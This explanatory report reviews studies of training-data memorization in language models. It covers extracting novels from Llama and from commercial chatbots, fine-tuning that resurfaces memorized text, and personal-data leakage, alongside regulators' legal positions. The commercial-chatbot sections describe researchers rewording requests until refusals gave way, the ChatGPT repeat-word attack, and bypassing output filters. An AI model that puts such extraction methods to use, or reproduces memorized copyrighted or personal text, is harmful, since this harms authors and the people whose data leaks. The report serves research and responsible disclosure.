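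chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.01 and the user tries 100 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the user has about a 63% chance of getting the passage at least once. To raise that chance to 95%, the user needs about 300 attempts.

With an open-weight model, a tester can skip these attempts and compute q directly.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* shows that the older test, greedy decoding, can miss memorized text. For a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact 50-token suffix with a probability of 14.3%, so ten attempts would yield it at least once 79% of the time. Greedy decoding produces a slightly different version instead. The exact suffix and two near-copies have a combined probability of almost 36%.

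### A sliding window through 200 books

In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues used this measure to test 200 individual books on 14 open-weight models, in more than 3,000 experiments. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train Llama. The researchers drew half of the books at random. For the other half, they chose works by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs, popular titles and some obscure ones.

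The researchers start with a window of 100 tokens at the beginning of a book. They use the first 50 as a prefix and compute the probability that the model continues with exactly the next 50. They then move the window forward 10 characters and repeat the test until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so it yields about 27,000 tests. The windows overlap this much because the researchers did not know how the developers had divided the books during training, and a model may reproduce a passage from one starting point but not from another nearby.

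The researchers computed the probabilities for a common sampling method that picks each token from the model's 40 most probable ones. If any correct token falls outside those 40, the passage gets a probability of zero. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000 attempts, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

To summarize a whole book, they calculated its coverage:

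coverage = characters inside at least one extracted suffix ÷ characters in the book

Coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The table shows how coverage changes when a passage needs a higher probability to count. It compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta.

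| Model and book | Coverage at 1% or higher | Coverage at 10% or higher | Coverage at 50% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
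| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

About 43% of the first *Harry Potter* book lies in passages that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces exactly at least half the time when given the 50 tokens before them. The Understanding AI article *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* reported a similar figure from the study's first version.

The same model had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. It reproduces passages covering 54.39% of the book with a probability of at least 25%. The file also contained an editor's foreword and an appendix, which the model had not memorized.

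Coverage counts a character if any of the windows over it succeeds, which makes it a generous measure in one respect. It also combines the results of thousands of separate prompts, each containing real text from the book. Anyone who tried to copy a novel this way would already need about half of its text to get the rest. A passage at the 0.1% threshold would take 1,000 attempts on average, and nothing would show which output was correct.

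### Recovering *Harry Potter* from its first words

Cooper and colleagues tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run. They gave the model the opening characters of the first chapter, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They then used beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once, in this case eight, and keeps the most probable. Beam search involves no random choice, so the same settings give the same text every time.

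The model generated 50 tokens at a time, and the program added them to the prompt. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest tokens to make room for new ones. The prompt soon contained no text the researchers had copied from the story. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they gave it one other kind of help. The program inserted the next heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE," and let the model continue.

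The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitalization and italics formatting, although the model occasionally skipped a single-line paragraph.

The researchers used about 100 lines of ordinary code and tried only a few settings and opening prompts before this worked. They call the result an extreme case, not representative of most books they tested. But one case is enough to disprove the existence claim for this model, since the story was not in the prompt or the code. The result also contradicts LeCun's testimony about whole novels, at least for a model without Meta's mitigations.

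### The books that Llama barely memorized

Llama 3.1 70B memorized more of the 200 books than any other model in the study, but its coverage of most of them was below 2%, closer to its result for *Sandman Slim* than for *Harry Potter*. The researchers extracted almost nothing except the copyright notice from *M. Butterfly*, a play by David Henry Hwang, another *Kadrey* plaintiff. The result was much the same for Graham Greene's *The Third Man*, which was in the random half of the sample. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* fell in between, with coverage of about 12.5% in Llama 3.1 70B.

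The researchers tested random passages from across Books3 and could extract only about 0.6% of them from Llama 3.1 70B. That average would support a claim that memorization is rare, even though the same model had memorized effectively all of *1984*.

The threshold for extraction matters here too. A passage with a probability of 0.1% is unlikely to appear for any one user, but if a million people each entered the same prefix, about 1,000 would receive the exact continuation. Cooper and colleagues also report that beam search can often produce a near-verbatim copy of such a passage on the first try.

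Coverage also differed greatly between models of similar size. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, another book from the random half, it was about 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B. The developers of the DeepSeek and Qwen models have not disclosed whether they used Books3, so those models may have seen less of the book.

A book's presence in the training data does not by itself mean that a model has memorized it. Meta trained every Llama model in the study on Books3, yet Llama 3 models generally memorized more of specific books than Llama 2 models of similar size, which memorized more than Llama 1 models. Pythia 12B was also trained on Books3, but its coverage of *Harry Potter* was below half a percent.

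### How both sets of results can be true

For most of the plaintiffs' books, the study's results match the expert evidence in *Kadrey*. There was no significant percentage of *Sandman Slim* for Lopes to find, and a better test would probably not have found one either.

*We Were Eight Years in Power*, by the plaintiff Ta-Nehisi Coates, is an exception. When Cooper and colleagues increased the prefix from 50 tokens to as many as 800, they could extract most of the book from Llama 3.1 70B, although they could not extract some long stretches. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B had memorized much less of the book.

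One likely reason for the difference is the kind of model tested. Cooper and colleagues tested completion models, which continue a given text. Meta applied its mitigations during the later training that prepares a model to answer users. That training may prevent a chatbot from reproducing text, but it does not protect a version of the model released without it.

The two sets of results also measure different things. The 50-token figure is the length of the longest copy in a single output, whereas coverage adds together many short copies. A model could reproduce 50 tokens, diverge from the original, and then reproduce another 50 when given the next prefix. Its longest copy would be 50 tokens, even if the copies together covered most of the book.

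Chhabria had to decide the case on the evidence the parties gave him. The first version of the book study appeared in May 2025, after the hearing and a month before he ruled for Meta on fair use. His finding concerned the works of thirteen authors, so the 50-word figure does not establish a limit on what Llama can reproduce from other books.

### Does the prefix give the answer away?

The sliding-window test uses a 50-token prompt to obtain a 50-token passage, so a critic might say that the tester has supplied half the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024). Software searches for a prompt that makes the model output a target passage, and the passage counts as memorized only if the prompt is shorter than the passage. A 50-token prompt for a 50-token passage would therefore fail. A short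 prompt has less room to contain the answer, so more of it has to come from the model.

But a prompt's length is a poor guide to how much it reveals about the target. The search adjusts the prompt until the model produces the target, so it can make a model produce text that was not in its training data. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues used the method to obtain a basketball player's remark from a model trained long before he made it. An ordinary prefix is the text that comes before the passage, and nobody has adjusted it to produce a particular continuation.

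A better way to test how much a prompt contributes is to use the same kind of prompt on text from outside the training data. When Cooper and colleagues asked a chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word, it did equally well with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it.

With book prefixes, by contrast, coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% in the 2025 study when the prefix length increased from 50 to 800 tokens. Coverage of Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025, after the model's training data ended, stayed at zero for every prefix length, apart from the copyright notice. This suggests that the longer prefixes did not simply give the model enough information to infer the text of *Beloved*.

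The *Harry Potter* run also easily meets the compression standard, because a few words and some chapter headings produced a whole novel. The objection is much stronger for ordinary use, since anyone who can prompt the model with 800-token extracts from *Beloved* probably has the book.

### Could the model have guessed?

Novels contain predictable phrases, and authors repeat themselves, so comparing a novel with unrelated new books might understate how much of it a capable model could guess. Cooper and colleagues therefore paired four books from Books3 with newer books by the same authors. For example, they compared Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a book in the same series published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff.

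For each pair, they found the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any 50-token passage of the newer book's own prose. Rounded up to the next power of ten, these maximums ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. The 0.1% threshold in the 2025 study is at least a billion billion times higher, so guessing can't realistically explain the passages that study counted.

The comparison also shows that the method does not find memorization in every book a model trained on. *Killer Instinct* was in Books3, but only one of its passages scored above the maximum for the newer book by the same author.

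At these much lower thresholds, the researchers found signs of memorization in 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Coates's book. As with *The Da Vinci Code*, these figures include passages that the model would not produce in any realistic number of attempts.

### Quotations from elsewhere

A model may also have learned a passage from a website that quotes the book. To test this, the 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues included Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. With Phi 4, they could extract text from only four small areas of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These contained widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention.

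The seven largest models in the main comparison had also all memorized the same two parts of the novel *Beloved*. Both parts contain famous quotations, and the researchers confirmed that many copies of those quotations exist online. Extracting a well-known sentence therefore does not prove that a developer trained a model on the book it came from.

Quotations are much less likely to explain how a model can reproduce an entire novel. They would have to cover almost every page of *Harry Potter*, including its least memorable paragraphs, and the model would have to join them in the right order. The model may still have learned the novel partly from other complete copies online. That could matter in a dispute about how a company obtained a book, but it doesn't affect whether the model contains a copy, because if the text comes out of the weights, the model has memorized it, whatever its source.

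### Famous books are not typical

*Harry Potter*, *1984* and *The Alchemist* are bestsellers, and text from popular books is often duplicated online. Cooper and colleagues included popular books because they expected models to have memorized more of them. The sample is therefore unsuitable for estimating how much of Books3 as a whole a model has memorized, and they warn against using it that way. It also covers only about one in a thousand of the books in the collection.

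This objection limits the finding but does not disprove it. The evidence does not suggest that Llama 3.1 70B contains copies of most books it trained on. But popular novels are among the works whose owners could lose the most money from copying, so a model that memorizes mainly famous books can still cause a serious copyright problem.

Fame is also an imperfect predictor of memorization. *Kitchen Table Wisdom*, a less famous title from the random half of the sample, fell into the same middle group as *Beloved*. Results differed even between books by the same author, including Coates's. Finding out whether a model has memorized a particular book requires testing that book. Anyone with enough computing power can do this for an open-weight model, but researchers who have extracted books from commercial services have had to work from outputs alone.

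## Commercial chatbots: what safeguards hide

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on their developers' servers, so outsiders cannot compute the probability that a model assigns to a passage, as they can with Llama 3.1. They can only send requests and read the replies, and most replies do not look copied. In January 2024, OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug." It also suggested, Fortune (2024) reported, that the *New York Times* had "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts."

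A chatbot that rarely outputs training text may have memorized little of it, or may have memorized a great deal that its safeguards block. Users can't tell which is true from ordinary use, so researchers have had to find ways around the safeguards.

### The layers between the weights and the user

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a completion model. In the second, they train that model on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers until it behaves like an assistant. The second stage also changes the weights, but it is usually far shorter.

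Assistant training makes extraction harder in two ways. The prefix-and-suffix test depends on the model continuing the user's text, but chat software marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins, so the model starts an answer instead. The model also learns to refuse or deflect some requests. When Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue a memorized sentence about the number of staff at the BBC, it replied that they hadn't provided complete information about the number.

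Output filters are separate programs that check a reply before the user sees it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, encountered Google's filter while testing Gemini 2.5 Pro. For books including *A Game of Thrones*, *Sapiens* and *Twilight*, the service often returned an empty reply with a code for recitation, the book's title, and the positions where the match began and ended. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books for the filter. The filter could instead compare replies with digital fingerprints of the books, and in either case this reference material is separate from the model. The blocked replies are better evidence about what the weights store, and they support the publishers' point that filters stop text the model would otherwise produce.

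Filters and the standing instructions that a developer adds to each conversation do not change the model's weights. Assistant training does change them, so only experiments can show whether it also erases memorized text.

### ChatGPT in 2023

The study by Nasr and colleagues concerns gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and a weakness that OpenAI has since addressed. But it remains one of the clearest demonstrations that a chatbot's normal behavior can conceal memorization.

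The researchers did not have OpenAI's training data, so they assembled nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for matches. They counted output as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared there. They chose that length by checking news articles written after one of the largest public datasets was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, the articles shared no more than 25 tokens in a row with that dataset, and the researchers doubled that number to be safe.

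At first ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing. When the researchers prompted it with short random snippets, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to a copied passage. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model without the conversational training.

The researchers then found an unusual kind of request that made ChatGPT stop answering like an assistant and produce raw text, which contained training data about 150 times as often as its normal answers did. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages, including paragraphs from novels, complete poems and a bitcoin address. Several hundred passages were over 1,000 characters long, and the longest, a website's terms of service, exceeded 4,000.

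The researchers also examined 15,000 outputs for personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and checked these against their web collection. They found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. This figure applies to outputs produced by the attack, not to ordinary conversations.

The automatic count missed many matches. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, compared with 70 in their own collection.

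The researchers' most useful experiment checked whether the standard prefix-and-suffix test could detect memorization in ChatGPT. They ran it on the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already produced, so they knew it had memorized all of them. ChatGPT completed the last 50 tokens exactly in 3.5% of cases, while the related instruct model did so in 75%. An auditor who relied on this test would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT had memorized very little of the sample. The two models had probably received different training after pretraining, so the passages both had memorized most likely came from pretraining.

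Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the weakness on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. According to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*, OpenAI began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms of service. This made the known attack harder to use but did not remove any text from the model.

### Novels from four commercial systems

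The 2023 attack recovered scattered passages that the researchers had not chosen in advance. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover particular books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They chose thirteen books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. Eleven of the thirteen were still under US copyright.

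The researchers gave the system a short passage from the beginning of each book and asked it to continue. Any further text from the book had to come from the system. Gemini and Grok continued the books on request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers automatically varied the request until one version worked.

The outputs contained skipped passages, repetitions and invented text, so a simple word-for-word comparison with the book would have failed. Ahmed and colleagues instead defined near-verbatim recall:

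near-verbatim recall = words in long matching passages ÷ words in the book

Their software finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the output and the book. It joins runs separated by a word or two and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to 10 words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. Words in the gaps and repeated passages do not count. Text that comes out in the wrong order may not count either, so the measure tends to understate how much a system reproduced.

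Near-verbatim recall also excludes paraphrase. GPT-4.1's version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones* had the same characters and events as the original, including a pale shape slipping between the trees, but its near-verbatim recall was zero.

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Ahmed and colleagues warn against using such figures to rank the systems, because they used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. Changing the settings for Gemini alone made a large difference.

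| System | Attempts needed to get past refusals | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced at least 94% of three other books: *1984*, which is still under US copyright, and *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, which are not. The copies had flaws, such as long stretches of the novel repeated in the *Gatsby* output.

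Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. None of the four systems got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel in the Books3 collection. As expected, they also failed to get past the opening of a control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of them to have trained on it.

The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is still about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok is about 3,700. A low percentage can also reflect a refusal rather than a lack of memorized text. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but the researchers recovered more when they restarted from later chapters of the books and retried after refusals.

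Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application. On 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that the technique was impractical for normal users and took more effort than buying the book (*AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data*, February 2026). It added that its model does not store copies of specific datasets but learns patterns and relationships between words. The other three companies did not respond to the newspaper, and The Atlantic reports that none of the AI companies in its article agreed to an interview.

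The first part of Anthropic's reply fairly describes its own product, since few people would spend $120 and send hundreds of requests to get a novel they could buy. It is less convincing for Gemini, which produced about three-quarters of the same novel for $2.44 without any attempt to get around a refusal. The second part repeats the existence claim, which is very hard to reconcile with a model that output nearly all of *1984* from a short opening.

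### Fine-tuning as a test of what remains

AI companies also let customers fine-tune commercial models on their own examples. In a study that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning to test whether memorized text survives assistant training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose in a named author's style. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books absent from the fine-tuning data.

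In one set of experiments, the training books and the test book were by the same author. In another, the researchers trained the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other writers. Altogether, they tested three models on 81 books.

The fine-tuned models reportedly reproduced 85–90% of the text of the most heavily memorized books. The longest verbatim passage was more than 460 words. DeepSeek produced over 400 consecutive words of a Joan Didion essay. When GPT-4o without fine-tuning was given the same kind of summary, it wrote passages that followed the plot in different words.

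Liu and colleagues concluded that the text was already in the weights from pretraining and that fine-tuning on real literature made it accessible again. The models could not have learned Didion's or Margaret Atwood's sentences from fine-tuning on Murakami's novels, which do not contain them. To test whether anyone expanding a detailed summary would hit on some of the original wording, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories, keeping the task and the test summaries the same. If the task were responsible, these models should have reproduced just as much, but they reported "near-zero extraction" in the conference abstract. Fine-tuning on public-domain books worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami.

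The three models also seemed to have memorized the same parts of the same books. The correlation between any two models' scores across the books was at least 0.90. At the level of individual words, the overlap between two models was 90–97% as high as the overlap between repeated samples from a single model. The most likely explanation is that the companies trained on much of the same text. More popular books had higher scores.

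### The dispute over the 85–90% figure

The headline percentage uses a much looser measure than near-verbatim recall. Liu and colleagues divided each book into excerpts of a few hundred words and generated 100 outputs for each. They marked every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book, after removing five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt. A book's score is the share of its words matched this way by at least one output.

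Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this procedure cannot support the figure. Cooper co-led the study of the four commercial systems and wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the fine-tuning results in court.

The first objection is that five words are too few to rule out coincidence. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel, and the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Coincidental matches become more likely when researchers compare a book with generated text about 100 times its length. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Liu and colleagues reported scores of 20–51% even though no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was based on.

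Cooper also points out that the summaries reveal names, events and their order. In an invented example, a book contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh," and the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a late-night decision to go down to the marsh. A capable model could write the original sentence without having seen the book. Removing five-word overlaps with the prompt would not catch such a case.

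The synthetic-story control also scored well above zero on the study's own measure. GPT-4o scored 19.4% on Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, up from 6.3% before any fine-tuning. If 19.4% is negligible in a control, a similar score elsewhere cannot show that a model has memorized a fifth of a book.

In a November 2026 revision, Liu and colleagues estimated how high the score would be by chance by comparing books with outputs the models had written for unrelated books. The average was 11.1%. The actual scores averaged 35.2% when the models were fine-tuned on books by the same author and 48.5% when they were fine-tuned on books by Murakami. The revision also changed the abstract's description of extraction after synthetic training from near zero to much lower.

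The new comparison accounts for common phrases but not for leakage from the summaries, because a summary of an unrelated book supplies the wrong names and events. Cooper had suggested a better control, which was to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended. Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much wording a summary shared with its excerpt and the length of the longest matching passage. This suggests that leakage does not explain the long passages, but the percentages also include many short ones.

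The agreement between the companies' models has a similar weakness. All three models worked from the same summaries, so any original wording left in them would tend to produce matches in the same places. Shared training data is still a plausible explanation, especially since open-weight models from different developers had memorized the same parts of *Beloved*.

None of this undermines the long passages, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. Of the matching runs longer than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt described. A summary of one scene can hardly supply 20 consecutive words of another. The study is therefore good evidence that commercial models retain verbatim text from books after assistant training, but the 85–90% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much they retain.

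### The same model before and after assistant training

Liu and colleagues also ran a more direct test on Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta has released the weights of both the completion model and the assistant trained from it. The completion model scored as high as 92.0% on their measure, and its longest verbatim passage was 2,680 words, far too long for chance or a summary to explain. The assistant's scores fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%. The lower end is about what the researchers measured for unrelated books in the commercial models. Judging by these scores, a user of the assistant would have had little reason to suspect that the model had memorized the books.

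After fine-tuning, the scores rose again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The problems Cooper describes affect the exact values, but they apply to all three versions of the model and cannot easily explain a fall and recovery of this size. Assistant training had mostly changed which text the model was likely to produce, and much of what it had memorized was still recoverable.

### How often users receive copied text

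These experiments do not measure how often ordinary users receive copied text, because the researchers were all looking for it. The closest figure is the 0.02% that Nasr and colleagues measured before their attack, but it comes from one old model prompted with random snippets that nobody would type. The Atlantic cites a study in which 8–15% of the text that language models generated also appeared verbatim on the web, though such a figure depends heavily on how short a match can be.

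OpenAI's complaint about examples chosen from many attempts is reasonable when the question is how often chatbots regurgitate training data. Regurgitation may well be rare in ordinary conversations, as OpenAI says. But that rarity is partly a result of the safeguards, so it doesn't show that the model has memorized little.

The effort needed to extract training text depends on the product. The researchers had to work to get past refusals in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, they asked for the continuation of a well-known book and got it. That request is unusual, but it isn't an attack on the system. All the commercial models in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer products may have better safeguards or have memorized less.

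Fine-tuning is also an ordinary commercial service, and writers already use AI tools to imitate a particular style. Few of them would repeat the full experiment. Cooper estimates that it cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, and it required a copy of each book to write the summaries and find the matches. But Liu and colleagues warn that someone who fine-tunes a model to write like a favorite author could receive that author's actual sentences without asking for them. The user might not notice without the book to compare against.

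## Personal data: the Hamburg regulator's claim

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (DPA) applied the existence claim to personal data. The DPA enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in the German city-state. Its non-binding discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), states that "no personal data is stored in LLMs."

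The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. People can ask whoever controls such data for a copy, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. If a model holds no personal data, none of these rights applies to it.

### The argument

The Hamburg DPA's argument starts with tokens, the fragments that software cuts text into before a model processes it. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments refers to anyone, and the same "M" appears at the end of "LLM".

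During training, the model learns how tokens relate to one another, for instance that "ller" (as in *Müller*) follows "Mü" more often than "he" (as in *Mühe*, "effort") does. The DPA regards this as a fact about German, not about a woman named Mia Müller. It contrasts tokens with IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data and which each point to a particular person. In the DPA's view, training removes such links and leaves general patterns. It adds that nobody can ever fully reconstruct the training data from a model.

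The DPA knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but answered that a match with the training data may be a coincidence. It also relied on a 2016 judgment, under which a person does not count as identifiable if identifying them would be illegal or take disproportionate time, cost and manpower. The DPA argued that extraction takes expertise, that attackers need the training data to check their results, and that bypassing a developer's safeguards could be an offense in Germany. It noted that the $200 Nasr and colleagues spent on their ChatGPT attack paid only for the queries, not for the researchers' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

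### What would follow for individuals

According to the Hamburg DPA, if a company's chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can ask the company to disclose, correct or erase personal data in the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but cannot ask anyone to remove data from the model's weights. In its view, data protection law also would not apply to a company storing a model on its server, and a company could lawfully use a model that another company had trained unlawfully. The developer would still be responsible for the training.

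The DPA nevertheless tells companies to install filters against the extraction of personal data. The advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with its thesis, because such a filter is useful only if there is something to extract. In a footnote, the DPA repeats its doubt that extractable records would count as personal data.

### Tokens can spell out an address

The point about tokens is true, but the same argument would imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data. A text file stores a name as a series of numbers, one for each letter, and no single letter refers to anyone. The name identifies a person because of the order of the letters. For a model, the relevant question is whether it can produce the tokens of a name in the right order.

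Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested this on 483 hand-checked email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile. They gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and used greedy decoding. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6% of the items exactly. Their percentages for each type correspond to 42 of 214 email addresses, 18 of 127 IP addresses and 6 of 142 phone numbers. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7% of the items.

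Some of these matches may not come from memorization. An email address often contains a name that appears just before it, so a model may be able to infer the address. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) raises this problem and proposes tests that control for cues in the prompt. Not every item relates to a private individual either, since companies also have phone numbers. But a model is very unlikely to guess a full phone number, so six correct ones show that splitting text into tokens does not prevent a model from retaining it.

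### Patterns can be about one patient

The claim that weights hold only general patterns is hardest to defend for models fine-tuned on confidential records. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. They left identifying details in the records to measure what the model would reproduce.

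Across 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Li and colleagues checked each one against the patient's notes. An age is easy to guess and rarely identifies anyone, and some of the names may belong to doctors, since the example they give is a doctor's signature. They also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records. These contained 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, and 98 sensitive details outside the standard list of identifiers, including histories of substance use. A hospital that removes identifiers automatically before training will therefore probably miss some.

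Overfitting does not explain all of this. In a related medical model, memorization had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass over the records, while diagnostic accuracy on new patients peaked only at the seventh.

A study of German hospital records found much less. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge reports to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the training inputs but not in the plans the models were trained to produce. When the researchers supplied the 50 tokens before a name, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B completed one name correctly, the same number as before fine-tuning. Gemma 3 12B completed 40, compared with 51 before fine-tuning.

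The original models had never seen these private records, so their correct answers must have been guesses or copied from the prompt. This supports the Hamburg DPA's warning about coincidence. When given the first letter of each name, the small Llama model produced 91 correct completions after fine-tuning, up from 25 before. But these completions repeated only 15 different names, the same number as before fine-tuning.

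Szep and colleagues also found that how often a name appeared in the discharge reports poorly predicted whether they could extract it. They suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. A developer therefore can't rely on how often names appear to tell which patients are at risk of exposure.

### How much effort is disproportionate?

Some extraction takes very little skill. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J 5,000 times with an email header whose "From", "To" and "Subject" lines were empty. On average, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data. The researchers excluded any addresses they could not find in the training data, because models readily invent plausible ones.

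The Hamburg DPA considers that check very expensive. But the legal test covers the means available to both outsiders and the organization that controls the data, and a developer usually has its own training data to check against. Someone who obtains a phone number can also check it by calling. The argument that an attacker would have to break the law is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can run without having to bypass a filter.

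The DPA's argument is stronger when an outsider is trying to extract a particular person's details from a well-protected commercial chatbot. The attacks that recovered personal details from GPT-2 and ChatGPT did not target particular people. This is a good reason to think the risk to most people is low, but not a good reason to think the weights contain no personal data.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

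The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked it whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, concludes that such a model does not always fall outside it. Training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

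Under the EDPB's test, a model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
2. that someone could obtain their personal data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on cost, time, available technology and who can get access to the model, including people not meant to have it. This legal standard is close to the one Hamburg applied. The main difference is that the EDPB applies it to each model separately, while Hamburg used it to draw a conclusion about all language models.

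Because the test applies "for any data subject", a low average extraction rate is not enough. A developer that samples a million passages and extracts almost none has learned little about whether the model would reproduce the details of the few people who appear many times in its training data.

The EDPB expects a developer that says its model is anonymous to provide evidence. Regulators should look at how the developer chose its sources, whether it filtered out personal data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy. They should also examine its tests against known attacks, including attempts to make the model regurgitate training data, and ask who ran them, when, and with what results. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. If the documentation does not let a regulator confirm that the developer's measures were effective, the regulator can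 find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

| Question | Hamburg DPA | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model hold personal data? | No | Yes, depending on the model |
| What does successful extraction show? | Probably not that the model stores personal data | That the model is not anonymous, if the means were reasonably likely to be used |
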